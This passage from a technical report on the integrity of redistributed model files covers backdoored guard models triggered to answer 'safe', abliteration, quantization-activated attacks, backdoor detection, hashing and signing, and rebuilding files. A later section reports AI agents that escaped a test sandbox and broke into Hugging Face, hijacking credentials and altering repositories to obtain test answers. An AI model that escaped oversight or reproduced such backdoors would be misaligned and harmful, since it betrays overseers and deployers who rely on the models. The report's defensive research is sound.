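The edit could raise the chosen token's score by about 4 logits, enough to make the model choose a plausible alternative but not a far-fetched one. For a guard model, the plausible alternative to "unsafe" is "safe". If those were the only two options, a shift of 4 logits would reverse any "unsafe" verdict that the model had given a probability below about 98%. Liu and Tsai didn't try this on a guard model, and an edit tuned to one message might not work on others. Repeating the conversion exactly and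 comparing the two files would expose the edit, since even one changed code would make them differ.

### Backdoors that wait for a trigger

A backdoor in the weights has the same effect as one in a chat template, but the model learns it during training, from examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. Surprisingly few examples are enough. When Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute put poisoned documents into the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, the same number of documents, such as 500, worked about equally well at every size. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a certain percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to attack.

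This backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* studied harmful behaviour in 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that larger models learned it from less poisoned data. Both results matter most to developers who train on text they didn't write. Someone who fine-tunes a copy of Wicket chooses all the examples and can include as many poisoned ones as they need.

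Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built something close to a backdoored guard model in *ToxScreen*. They made roughly 800 backdoored models from six ordinary chat models. They instructed some of these to classify messages as "safe" or "unsafe", and trained them to answer "safe" whenever a harmful message contained a trigger, which in some cases was just the word "pls".

With the strongest backdoor triggered, four of the six models passed 96% to 100% of harmful messages, Gemma 3 12B passed 70% and Llama 3.1 8B passed 15%. Without the trigger, they passed 0% to 14%. In Qwen3 4B, however, 97% of randomly chosen strings also changed the verdict to "safe". The backdoor in that model was therefore much less stealthy than its success rate suggests, because a guard that fails when someone adds almost any string wouldn't stay in use for long.

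Later safety training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites Anthropic research in which a range of safety training methods failed to remove one. A more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, has done better. It disturbs a model's internal activations to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to resist it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), this improved removal in the models tested, even though the defenders didn't know the trigger.

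Hughes and colleagues tried cutting out parts of the network instead. Removing half of the attention heads reduced the success rate of backdoors against refusals from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. A backdoor that gave answers a hostile tone became stronger when the researchers removed 90% of the network. The homework company would do better to discard a suspect copy and download another.

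### Removed refusals

Many chat models represent the decision to refuse along roughly one direction in their internal activations. Abliteration edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce activations along that direction, which largely eliminates refusals without further training.

Most people who publish altered models disclose the alteration, usually by including "abliterated" or "uncensored" in the model's name. Most of the thousands of copies that 10a Labs counted are of this kind, and their users get the modification the label describes.

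10a Labs' keyword search would have missed most copies that have lost their refusals but keep the original's name and model card. There seems to be no documented case of someone deliberately passing off an abliterated model as the developer's own. A converter could also mislabel a copy by accident, by shortening a long file name and dropping the word that identified the alteration.

An abliterated copy is fairly easy to recognise because the change is always active, so testing it with a few requests that the original refuses would reveal the edit. Abliteration also has little to remove from a guard model like Wicket, which labels messages and doesn't refuse them. Someone could make a comparable edit that pushed every verdict towards "safe", but a few plainly dangerous test messages would reveal that too.

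A backdoor that suppresses refusals only when triggered is harder to find, and looking at the refusal signal doesn't help. The *ToxScreen* team's blog post, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, compares the strength of this signal in clean and backdoored models. The strengths were almost the same in four of the six models, and the team considered the differences in general too small to use for detection.

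### Misbehaviour that appears only after quantization

A model can also behave well at full precision but badly once quantized. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to show this for k-quants, the family of GGUF types that includes Q4_K_M.

The attack works because rounding discards information. With a scale of 0.100, every weight between 0.35 and 0.45 becomes 0.400, so two models can have different weights at full precision and still become identical after quantization. Egashira and colleagues first trained a model to misbehave, then trained the misbehaviour away while keeping each weight within a range that would probably round to the same value. The full-precision model was harmless, but quantizing it brought back most of the bad behaviour.

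In real k-quants, the scale depends on all the weights in a block, so nobody can calculate these ranges exactly, but rough estimates were enough.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and covered nine quantization types: Q2_K, Q3_K_S, Q3_K_M, Q3_K_L, Q4_K_S, Q4_K_M, Q5_K_S, Q5_K_M and Q6_K. The first three rows of the table are for Llama 3.1 8B. The other rows come from a further test of how often attempts to get past refusals succeeded on smaller chat models.

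| Measure | Original, full precision | Altered, full precision | Altered, Q4_K_M |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Code without detected security flaws | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Jailbreaks that succeed, Llama 3.2 1B | 20.0% | 4.3% | 92.0% |
| Jailbreaks that succeed, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.3% | 0.0% | 75.0% |
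| Jailbreaks that succeed, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10.7% | 14.7% | 93.3% |
| Jailbreaks that succeed, Qwen2.5 3B | 6.0% | 8.0% | 93.7% |

At full precision, the altered Llama models looked safer than the originals, which might attract users. General ability barely changed at 4 bits. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the Llama model altered to write insecure code scored 64.6%, compared with 65.9% for the original at full precision.

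An attacker doesn't need to know which type a converter will choose, because one altered model can target all nine at once. The paper's headline figures come from this version of the attack. The differences between the full-precision and quantized models were 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for the inserted brand name and 30.1 for refusals, but each figure is for the type that worked best. For Q4_K_M, the differences were still large, at 63.9, 76.2 and 21.8 points.

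The attack carried over only partly to two other quantization methods, HQQ and GPTQ. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, it still produced insecure code, but the brand name appeared in just over 1% of answers, compared with 40% for GGUF. The main experiments used k-quants made without an importance matrix. Many converters use one, which might make their files less vulnerable.

Liu and Tsai ran the *Mind the Gap* code on a model with 0.5 billion weights and didn't get a working attack. They call the run preliminary. Their model was also smaller than any in the main experiments, so the failure is weak evidence about larger models, but it suggests that the attack takes some skill to reproduce.

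Someone converting a model can defend against this attack by adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing, which moves many of them out of the ranges the attacker relied on. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 was enough for Llama 3.1 8B, but Qwen2.5 3B needed 0.001, a level that made the Llama model noticeably worse. Egashira and colleagues found these values by trial and error.

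In this attack, the person converting the weights is honest. If Wicket's volunteer had started from a version of Wicket that someone claimed to have improved, they could have tested it at full precision, found nothing wrong, converted it correctly and published a guard that fails. Anyone who repeated the conversion would get the same bad file. Starting from the laboratory's own release avoids the problem, unless the laboratory is the attacker.

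### Searching for a backdoor without the trigger

A defender who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger. Microsoft's scanner looks for traces that backdoors tend to leave in a model's behaviour. Hughes and colleagues tried thousands of candidate triggers. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) searched the weights without running the model. The three methods were tested on different models and backdoors, so their success rates aren't directly comparable.

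| Method | What the defender needs | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The suspect's weights and tokenizer | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Candidate triggers (Hughes and colleagues) | The weights, a behaviour to look for and a list of candidates | Real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests | Frequent in models that are easy to jailbreak |
| Reading the weights (Khilar) | The weights, the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 clean models after an adjustment, 2 of 6 without it |

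Microsoft's scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that created the backdoor. It prompts the model with markers from the model's chat template, which can make the model repeat parts of those examples. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the paper behind the scanner, reports that this often yields complete examples, including the trigger, the prompt and the intended output.

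The scanner then picks out and ranks suspicious fragments. A real trigger draws most of the model's attention, almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and makes the output much more predictable. The defender doesn't need the trigger's exact wording, since part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor.

Microsoft tested models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. All 36 detections were of backdoors with one fixed output. For backdoors that produced insecure code, which varies from answer to answer, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models tested. The scanner can't repair a model, and AI News notes that the main remedy is to discard it.

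There were no false alarms among 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Even at a rate of 1%, more than 2,000 of Hugging Face's GGUF repositories would be wrongly flagged. A company checking one model could tolerate that rate much more easily than a hub could.

The scanner may also miss triggers that aren't fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one wouldn't have activated it. The paper tested random sampling, not Microsoft's complete scanner, but a topic seems much harder to extract than a memorised phrase.

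Hughes and colleagues searched for the trigger more directly, by adding each of about 24,000 strings to about 150 prompts and ranking the strings by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. Testing one model this way takes roughly 3.6 million prompts, though a guard model's one-word answers are quick to generate. Because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, the test shows whether a listed trigger stands out, not whether a defender would think to include it. Testing the model's whole vocabulary would cover all single-token triggers, but no list can cover every phrase.

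Other strings often worked as well as the real trigger, because the backdoor training had made some models easy to jailbreak in general. A defender could reject such a model without finding the trigger. Automated searches that gradually adjust a text until the model misbehaves found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. The team's blog post describes a method that also measures how strongly a string disturbs the weights involved in refusing. The method recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

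According to the blog post, nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing which behaviour to look for, since the model acts normally until the trigger appears. This is a serious problem for general chat models but a smaller one for Wicket, because the failure that matters most is labelling an unsafe message "safe".

Khilar's method compares a fine-tuned model with its base model and measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. All fine-tuning changes some tokens' scores, and two unrelated clean models had similar rankings (a correlation of 0.78). Khilar therefore standardises each score using several clean models:

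standardised score = (suspect's score − clean average) / clean standard deviation

The method takes the token with the highest result as its candidate. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the candidate was part of the real trigger. In one model, the trigger began with "Quartz ledger", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

The 14 models were small, with well under a billion weights, and their task was artificial. An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it. When Khilar trained models to keep this score low, the method missed the trigger every time, and the backdoors still worked perfectly. A 4-bit copy would also add rounding errors to the comparison.

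Khilar cites proofs that an attacker who directly constructs the weights of certain networks can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights will find. Those proofs don't cover language models fine-tuned on poisoned examples, which is the more likely case for a copy. But detection is also hard in practice. Qin, Hua and colleagues recovered triggers from models with toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings.

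### Known cases outside research

No weight-level backdoors appear to have been confirmed in public copies, apart from those that researchers planted. 0DIN's *Poison in the Pipeline* says there are few well-documented cases of real-world poisoning, and its own example is a production model, not a redistributed copy. The attackers whom security firms caught on Hugging Face in 2026 used pickle files, scripts and templates.

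No cases have been confirmed, but this is weak evidence that none exist. Hugging Face's scanners search for malicious code, and nobody seems to have published a search of a whole hub for backdoors in weights. A backdoor also causes no complaints until someone uses the trigger. Even then, an operator whose guard model let a dangerous message through would probably assume it was an ordinary mistake, since the unaltered model makes many of them.

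The low number could also be accurate. Malware that steals passwords is useful to an attacker as soon as a victim runs it, while a backdoor in the weights takes training and may never be useful. With most models, the attacker has to hope that a user will type the trigger.

A guard model is an exception, because the attacker can send it the trigger. Someone who planted a backdoor in the company's copy of Wicket could open the homework chatbot and type the trigger along with a message that Wicket is supposed to block.

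## What file hashes and digital signatures prove

If the homework company discards a suspect copy of Wicket and downloads another, it can't tell by looking at the weights whether the new file is the right one. It can compare the file's hash with one it trusts and, if the laboratory has signed its release, also check the signature.

### What a matching hash shows

Most hubs use the SHA-256 hash function, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash. If a single bit of the file changes, about half the bits of the hash change, so two nearly identical copies of a model have hashes that look unrelated. Nobody has published a practical way to build a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one.

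If two files have the same hash, they are identical, bit for bit. A match therefore rules out even the small edits to weights that Liu and Tsai's statistical test missed. But it is only as reliable as the hash the company compares against, because a dishonest mirror or download proxy can supply an altered file along with that file's hash.

The mirror's own hash still exposes a damaged download. If the company recorded that hash last month, it also exposes a file that somebody has replaced since. To detect a change that the mirror itself made, the company needs a hash from a place the mirror doesn't control, such as the laboratory's website.

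The laboratory can't supply a hash for the company's 4-bit file because it never made that file. The best available hash is the one for the volunteer's upload. A match would show that the stranger who copied the file to another hub didn't change it. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because the stranger may have edited only a line of metadata, or the volunteer may have published a newer version.

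### Hashes on the hubs, and pinned commits

Hugging Face displays the SHA-256 hash of each large file, ModelScope also lists SHA-256 hashes, and Ollama's registry lists the hash of each part of a model. Anyone can compare a copy on one hub with its source on another without downloading either, which is how KIberblick recognised the malicious Qwen3 model in Ollama's registry. The comparison works only if both hubs report the correct hashes, so a careful user also hashes the downloaded file.

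Small files need separate checks. For text files such as configurations and chat templates, Hugging Face relies on Git's own identifiers. Git doesn't calculate these with SHA-256, so they won't match the output of an ordinary SHA-256 tool. Ollama can store a template separately from the GGUF file, in which case a matching hash for the GGUF file doesn't verify the template that the model will use.

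A commit identifier covers the whole repository. Git calculates it from the contents of the small files, the hashes of the large ones, the identifier of the previous commit and a few details such as the author and date. Changing one shard (one of the files that together hold the weights) or one word of the template creates a new commit with a new identifier. The name "main", which most software requests by default, is a label that moves to the newest commit.

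Pinning a download to a commit protects users from later changes by the repository's owner. It protects them less against the hub, because download tools generally request a commit's files and accept what arrives without recalculating the commit's identifier. The company could guard against both by recording the hash of every file when it reviews the model. It should also keep its own copy, since a pinned download fails if the owner deletes the repository.

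### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

Hashes are inconvenient for public releases because every user needs a trustworthy way to get new ones from the laboratory for each version. With digital signatures, users only need to learn once which key or identity belongs to the laboratory. The laboratory signs each release with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

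Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present a common format for signing models. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed it with companies including Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. It works with any file format, and the process has five steps:

1. The signing program hashes every file in the model's folder, including the weights, configuration, tokenizer and template.
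2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the manifest and signature together in one small, separate file.
4. The user's program checks that the signature is valid for the manifest and comes from the signer the user expects.
5. It hashes the downloaded files and compares each result with the manifest.

Verification succeeds only if both of these conditions hold:

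- the expected signer's signature is valid for the manifest
- SHA-256(file) = hash in the manifest, for every file listed

The manifest's entries must be in a fixed order before signing, because the same list in a different order would have a different signature. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore includes a step that puts the manifest into a standard form. The paper also suggests splitting very large files into portions, so that a computer can hash several at once.

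Signing each file separately would be simpler, but it would let someone combine files that don't belong together. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) raises this problem. For instance, an attacker could pair Wicket's current weights with the template from an older version, and every signature would still be valid. Packing the whole model into one signed archive would prevent this, but it would force users to download files they don't need. With a manifest, someone who uses only the safetensors files in a repository can check those and ignore the pickle versions.

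The separate signature file is particularly useful for mirrors because anyone who copies the original files can copy the signature with them, and it will verify on any hub. However, if the manifest includes the README and the copier adds a line to it, the complete check fails even though the weights are identical.

### Keys, certificates and a public log

OpenSSF Model Signing lets publishers choose what kind of key to use. They can use a bare key pair, but then users must find out for themselves whose key it is. They can also use a certificate, which is a statement that links a key to a name. Publishers can issue their own certificates, which prove little to a stranger, or get one from a certificate authority, an organisation that checks the name before issuing one.

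All three options require the publisher to protect a private key, possibly for years. A thief who copied it could sign anything in the publisher's name. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids this by issuing certificates that expire quickly. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the signer, either a person or an automated training job, first proves their identity through an existing login system, such as GitHub's. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model.

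The signature and certificate also go into a public log. The log shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid, so users can still verify the model years later. The publisher can watch the log for signatures it didn't make.

An insider with access to the right login could still sign a new model and pass it off as the company's. The log would only make the signature visible, and someone at the company would have to be checking the log to notice it. Sigstore goes too far in saying that this monitoring prevents a rogue insider from doing so. Short-lived certificates also move the risk from the key to the login, so a publisher that signs with a GitHub account has to protect that account as carefully as it would have protected a key.

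Maruseac and colleagues note that a laboratory can run a private version of Sigstore if it doesn't want its signing activity in a public log. Outsiders may then be unable to inspect the private log.

### A changed shard and a changed template

Suppose the laboratory signs Wicket's full-precision release, which has four shards of weights. Someone publishes copy A, with one row of numbers changed in the third shard. Someone else publishes copy B, with one hazard category missing from the template. The table gives the first four characters of each file's hash (the values are invented).

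| File | Signed manifest | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shard 1 | a907 | a907 | a907 |
| Shard 2 | 1be4 | 1be4 | 1be4 |
| Shard 3 | 62d0 | f38c | 62d0 |
| Shard 4 | c75a | c75a | c75a |
| Configuration | 5c1e | 5c1e | 5c1e |
| Tokenizer | 88f3 | 88f3 | 88f3 |
| Chat template | 0d96 | 0d96 | e41b |

Verification fails for both copies. The company can tell from the hashes which file changed in each copy, but not how serious the change is. In a GGUF copy, the weights and template share one file and one hash, so a mismatch wouldn't show which of them changed. The company would have to compare the file's parts with another tool.

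The check also fails if a file is missing. In Red Hat's demonstration, the reader signs a copy of IBM's Granite model, deletes config.json and gets the error "Signature mismatch". Users should also reject files that aren't in the manifest, because an attacker could leave Wicket's signed files intact and add a malicious Python file next to them.

The person behind copy A could put f38c into the manifest, but the laboratory's signature would then no longer match the manifest. They could then sign the new manifest with their own key, which would produce a valid signature from the wrong signer. This is why Sigstore's verification command has the user enter the expected signer's identity. A user who copies that identity from the mirror's page will accept the attacker's signature.

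Leaving out the signature file would be easier for the attacker. The company would notice only if it knew the laboratory signs its models and refused to run an unsigned one.

### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. NVIDIA calls itself the first major model hub to offer cryptographic signing. Hugging Face also supports signed commits, but leaves signing to uploaders. When a publisher signs every model, rather than just a few important ones, a missing signature is itself a warning.

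NVIDIA's catalogue includes models made by other companies. A screenshot on the same page shows Meta's Llama 3.1 with a "Signed" badge. NVIDIA's signature shows that a user has the files NVIDIA published, but to find out whether they match Meta's release, the user would still have to compare them with Meta's files.

Models in NVIDIA's catalogue are signed automatically, but the signature protects only users who check it. They have to install a verification tool, download the model and its signature with separate commands, fetch NVIDIA's certificate and run the check. NVIDIA also recommends checking the hash of the verification tool itself, since a fake tool could report any model as valid.

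Users who follow NVIDIA's instructions download the certificate from the same catalogue service as the models. An attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together. Users can reduce this risk by saving the certificate and using that copy to verify later downloads.

NVIDIA is an easy case because it both publishes the models and runs the hub. Its example doesn't show how common signing is on Hugging Face, where anyone can upload and where most of the copies this report covers originated. In 2025, advocates of model signing still described signature checks by such hubs as future work. Red Hat listed integration with Hugging Face as a future possibility. Sigstore proposed that hubs verify signatures when a model is uploaded and display the result on its page. CoSAI recommended in September that hubs check signatures and reject suspicious uploads.

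OpenSSF intends users to check signatures each time they use a model, including when they build another model from it. CoSAI suggests checking once after the download and again just before loading, because someone could alter the file on disk in between. The check before loading would require support in programs such as llama.cpp and Ollama, or at least a script that runs before them. The homework company could write such a script for its one file, using a recorded hash if no signature exists.

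### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows who signed a set of files and that the files haven't changed since. Anyone can sign a model, including one they didn't make. In Red Hat's demonstration, readers download IBM's model and sign it with their own account. Mir2k, the account that hid a Windows program in two GGUF models, could have given both valid signatures.

CoSAI accepts this and asks users to decide whom they trust before they look at what has been signed. If a signer's claim turns out to be false, users can stop trusting that signer. This works well when the signer is a known laboratory with a reputation to lose, less well when the signer is a volunteer whom users may know only by an account name, and hardly at all when the signer is an attacker who plans to use an identity once.

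A signature also cannot reveal tampering that happened before signing. CoSAI warns that a malicious insider could change a model between the end of training and its publication, so it recommends signing as early as possible. The same paper cites the SolarWinds attack as an example of what can happen when signing keys leak, but the attackers actually inserted their code while SolarWinds was building its software, and the company then signed the result itself. A laboratory whose training systems were compromised could sign a backdoored Wicket in the same way.

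A signature also remains valid after the signed version is out of date. If the laboratory fixes a serious fault in Wicket and signs a new version, a mirror could keep offering the faulty one, and it would still pass every check. The company has to find out separately which version is current.

Publishers can sign a model's files and also statements about the model, such as a benchmark score, which is CoSAI's example. If the laboratory signed Wicket's detection and false-alarm rates, a mirror could not inflate them unnoticed. The signature would make the laboratory accountable for the figures, but they could still be wrong, and they would describe only the full-precision files.

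The laboratory's signature doesn't cover the volunteer's 4-bit file either, because that file isn't in the manifest. CoSAI asks whoever makes a quantized version to sign it as a new model. If the volunteer did, the company could check that its file is the volunteer's, but would need other evidence to connect that file to the laboratory's signed weights. A copy of the laboratory's signature file in the volunteer's GGUF repository might reassure visitors, but verification would fail for anyone who tried it.

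If users insist on a signature and know whose to expect, signing nearly eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering a model that is supposed to be an exact copy. It doesn't protect users who never check, and it doesn't help with a conversion that the original developer didn't sign. CoSAI's claim that signing "completely" eliminates the risk is therefore too strong.

### When the hub itself is compromised

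The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's internal systems in July 2026 ran on OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) explains that it was testing the models' hacking abilities with some safeguards turned off when the agents escaped from the test environment. They targeted Hugging Face because they had inferred that it might hold the answers to the test.

According to OpenAI's later technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets, gained administrator-level access to a group of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also modified one private source repository and proposed merging the change, but the change never reached a release.

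The agents had another possible route to public models. On 10 July, one of them found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the hub. With such a credential, an attacker can replace a model through an ordinary upload. CNA's *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had hijacked user accounts as early as May. OpenAI says that agents used six exposed credentials that month to create a new repository, and that it has no evidence connecting this work to the July break-in.

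Hugging Face first reported no tampering with public models, then published a more detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to a summary by the consultancy noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the timeline states that the break-in didn't affect public models and that Hugging Face's published software packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) matched their expected hashes. The summary mentions hash comparisons only for this software and doesn't explain how Hugging Face checked the models.

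Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches in its source code, according to noze, but OpenAI describes a modified repository and a branch that was later deleted. Both accounts could be correct if the review described what remained after the clean-up.

Most of this evidence comes from the two companies involved. Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists, and OpenAI had the security firm CrowdStrike validate its key findings, but noze still considered independent confirmation lacking after the timeline appeared. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) is an outside analysis of files the agents left in two public repositories. It covers less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted more than four days, so it can't show whether a model changed.

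Probably none did. The agents wanted test answers, and altering somebody's guard model wouldn't have helped them. But HiddenLayer found tools that went well beyond that goal, and evidence of a change to a container image that it couldn't explain.

The agents also tampered with OpenAI's internal store of temporary copies of software from the internet. They made it save their own container image under the name of a trusted one. Any machine that requested the trusted image by name could have received the substitute, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. A machine that requested the trusted image by its hash would have rejected the substitute.

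An attacker with similar control of a model hub could change Wicket's weights, the hashes displayed on the site and the files returned for a pinned commit. A "Signed" badge wouldn't help, because the attacker could display that too. Users would notice the change if they had recorded the old hashes or checked the laboratory's signature on their own computers. The attacker couldn't forge that signature without also getting into the laboratory's signing system. If the hub signed uploads for their owners, as Sigstore suggests for unsigned models, users would have less protection, because an attacker who controlled the hub might be able to sign the altered files.

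Publishers can use the same method to check Hugging Face's finding for their own models. The laboratory could do this in minutes by downloading Wicket from the hub and comparing it with the files it uploaded. Only the volunteer, or someone with an earlier download, could check the 4-bit copy this way.

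## Rebuilding a converted file from its source

Someone can repeat the conversion to check whether the volunteer's 4-bit copy of Wicket came from the laboratory's weights, which neither a hash nor a signature can show. If the result is identical to the volunteer's copy, bit for bit, the volunteer didn't change any weights during quantization. This check is called re-derivation. In October 2026, Liu and Tsai published a study of how often outsiders can do it for the files people download.

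### The inputs to a conversion

Liu and Tsai describe a quantized file with a formula:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

Q is the finished file and T is the quantization process. The other letters stand for the inputs:

- W is the weights that go into the quantizer, normally a 16-bit GGUF file.
- θ is the recipe, which gives the quantization type of each tensor.
- C is the calibration data, in practice the importance matrix. It is empty if the converter didn't use one.
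- M is everything in the file apart from the weights, such as the tokenizer and the chat template.
- E is the build environment: the version of llama.cpp, the compiler that built it, the compiler's settings and the type of processor.

The first four inputs don't determine the result of quantization, because different builds of the same program can do the arithmetic slightly differently.

W is one of the easier inputs to get, because a rebuilder can start from the laboratory's safetensors files and repeat the conversion to 16 bits. Liu and Tsai did this for one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and reproduced the publisher's 16-bit file exactly. A newer version of the conversion program gave the same weights but different metadata.

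A GGUF file's tensor table lists the type of each tensor, so the finished file contains the recipe. spicyneuron's *Create optimized quants by using similar GGUFs as templates* offers a tool that reuses these settings from an existing file.

The importance matrix has to come from the converter, because when Liu and Tsai recomputed one, even tiny differences from the original changed many tensors. Some converters publish their matrix, including Unsloth, whose conversions of one Qwen model had more than five million downloads in five days.

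That leaves the build environment, for which GGUF has no field.

### A census of 198 repositories

In August 2026 Liu and Tsai took the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads on Hugging Face in the previous 30 days. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. The researchers chose one file from each, preferably a Q4_K_M version, and downloaded only the header. They then checked four things:

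1. whether the source weights were available
2. whether the publisher had recorded the quantization program and its version
3. whether the importance matrix was available, if the publisher had used one
4. whether the publisher had recorded anything about the build environment

A file had to pass all four checks. Liu and Tsai call the share that passes the Independent Verifiability Rate:

rate = files an outsider can rebuild bit for bit / files examined

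None of the 198 repositories passed all the checks. Of these, 148 (75%) passed both the first and third, so those two weren't the main obstacle. That figure is an upper limit, because it counts a fine-tuned model as having a source if its parent model's weights are public. It falls to 111 if the repository itself has to include the full-precision file.

No file could have passed on its metadata alone, but publishers could also describe the build on the model card, so Liu and Tsai searched all 198 cards. Nineteen listed the llama.cpp version, 18 of them from two publishers who use a standard template. One listed some of the build settings. None listed the compiler, the processor type or the setting that turned out to matter most.

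The census measured what publishers write down, but a rebuilder who lacks a record of the build can still try a few likely builds and see whether one produces a matching file. The missing record also matters less for some files. Liu and Tsai expect the build to affect the 154 of the 198 files whose quantization involves searching for a scale, but they haven't shown that it affects the other 44.

### Seven of eight files matched

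Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories. All four belong to the converter bartowski, who publishes the 16-bit files and importance matrices and names the version of llama.cpp. The researchers used a Linux PC with an x86 processor and an Apple computer with an ARM processor.

The table shows how many tensors matched exactly. In the "Card only" column, the researchers used the published files and the standard recipe for the type named on the card. In the other columns, they used the recipe from the finished file. "Fusing" is the compiler setting that makes the two machines differ.

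| File | Tensors | PC, card only | PC, with recipe | Apple, with recipe | Apple, with recipe, fusing off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 252 | 441 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
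| Qwen3.5-4B, Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 | 141 |

Using only the model card, the researchers reproduced one of the eight files exactly. When they added the recipe and the compiler setting, which the card omitted, seven files matched on the PC and five on the Apple machine. On the PC, the recipe alone was enough because the standard build already had fusing turned off.

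Two of the Apple mismatches are harmless. In each, a single tensor contained all-zero blocks that the two processors stored as different codes. Both codes stand for zero, so the model behaves the same.

The file that never matched, the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B, came from an older version of llama.cpp, which compiled its quantization code for the processor of the machine it was built on. Liu and Tsai tried six builds, and none produced a close match. They also failed to rebuild a 4-bit Qwen2.5-1.5B file from the same period, getting three different results in four attempts, none of which matched the publisher's file.

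Rebuilds of newer files matched more closely. Bartowski offers the smallest Qwen3.5 model in 23 quantized versions, and all of them matched when rebuilt with the recipe, though none did from the model card alone. For a Q4_K_M version of IBM's Granite model, using the recipe raised the number of matching tensors from 263 to all 363.

These results show that many of the files are reproducible, even though none passed the census. At least three of the 198 files that Liu and Tsai scored can be rebuilt by someone who guesses the environment, and the true number is probably much higher. But all the test files came from one converter, who discloses more than most. Patodiya's exact rebuilds of five of Ollama's broken files are useful additional evidence, because they came from a different publisher. (They are also a reminder that an exact match doesn't mean the model works.)

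### How a compiler setting changes the weights

The two machines differ because of an operation called a fused multiply-add. Many calculations have the form a × b + c. A processor can multiply, round the product, add c and round again, or it can use a fused multiply-add, which does everything in one step and rounds only at the end.

Suppose a computer that keeps three significant digits calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. In separate steps, the computer rounds this to 5.61, subtracts 5.60 and gets 0.01. In a fused step, it gets 0.0088. The fused answer is more accurate, but for rebuilding a file it matters only that the two answers differ.

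Real processors keep more digits, so the differences are tiny. They matter because the quantizer does many such calculations while it searches for a block's scale. Usually one scale has a clearly lower total error. In the earlier example with eight weights, the total errors for scales of 0.100 and 0.101 differed by about 5%, far too much for a rounding difference to change which was lower. But a large model has millions of blocks, and in some of them two scales have almost the same error. The quantizer can then select different scales depending on whether the calculations are fused or separate, which can give some weights different codes.

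The compiler decides whether to fuse a multiplication and an addition into one instruction. On the Apple machine, it fused them by default. The standard PC build targeted basic x86 processors, which have no fused instruction. Inria's *FP_CONTRACT OFF*, a note by programmers at the French research institute, warns that a compiler may start fusing when someone builds a program for their own machine's processor. The older version of llama.cpp was built this way.

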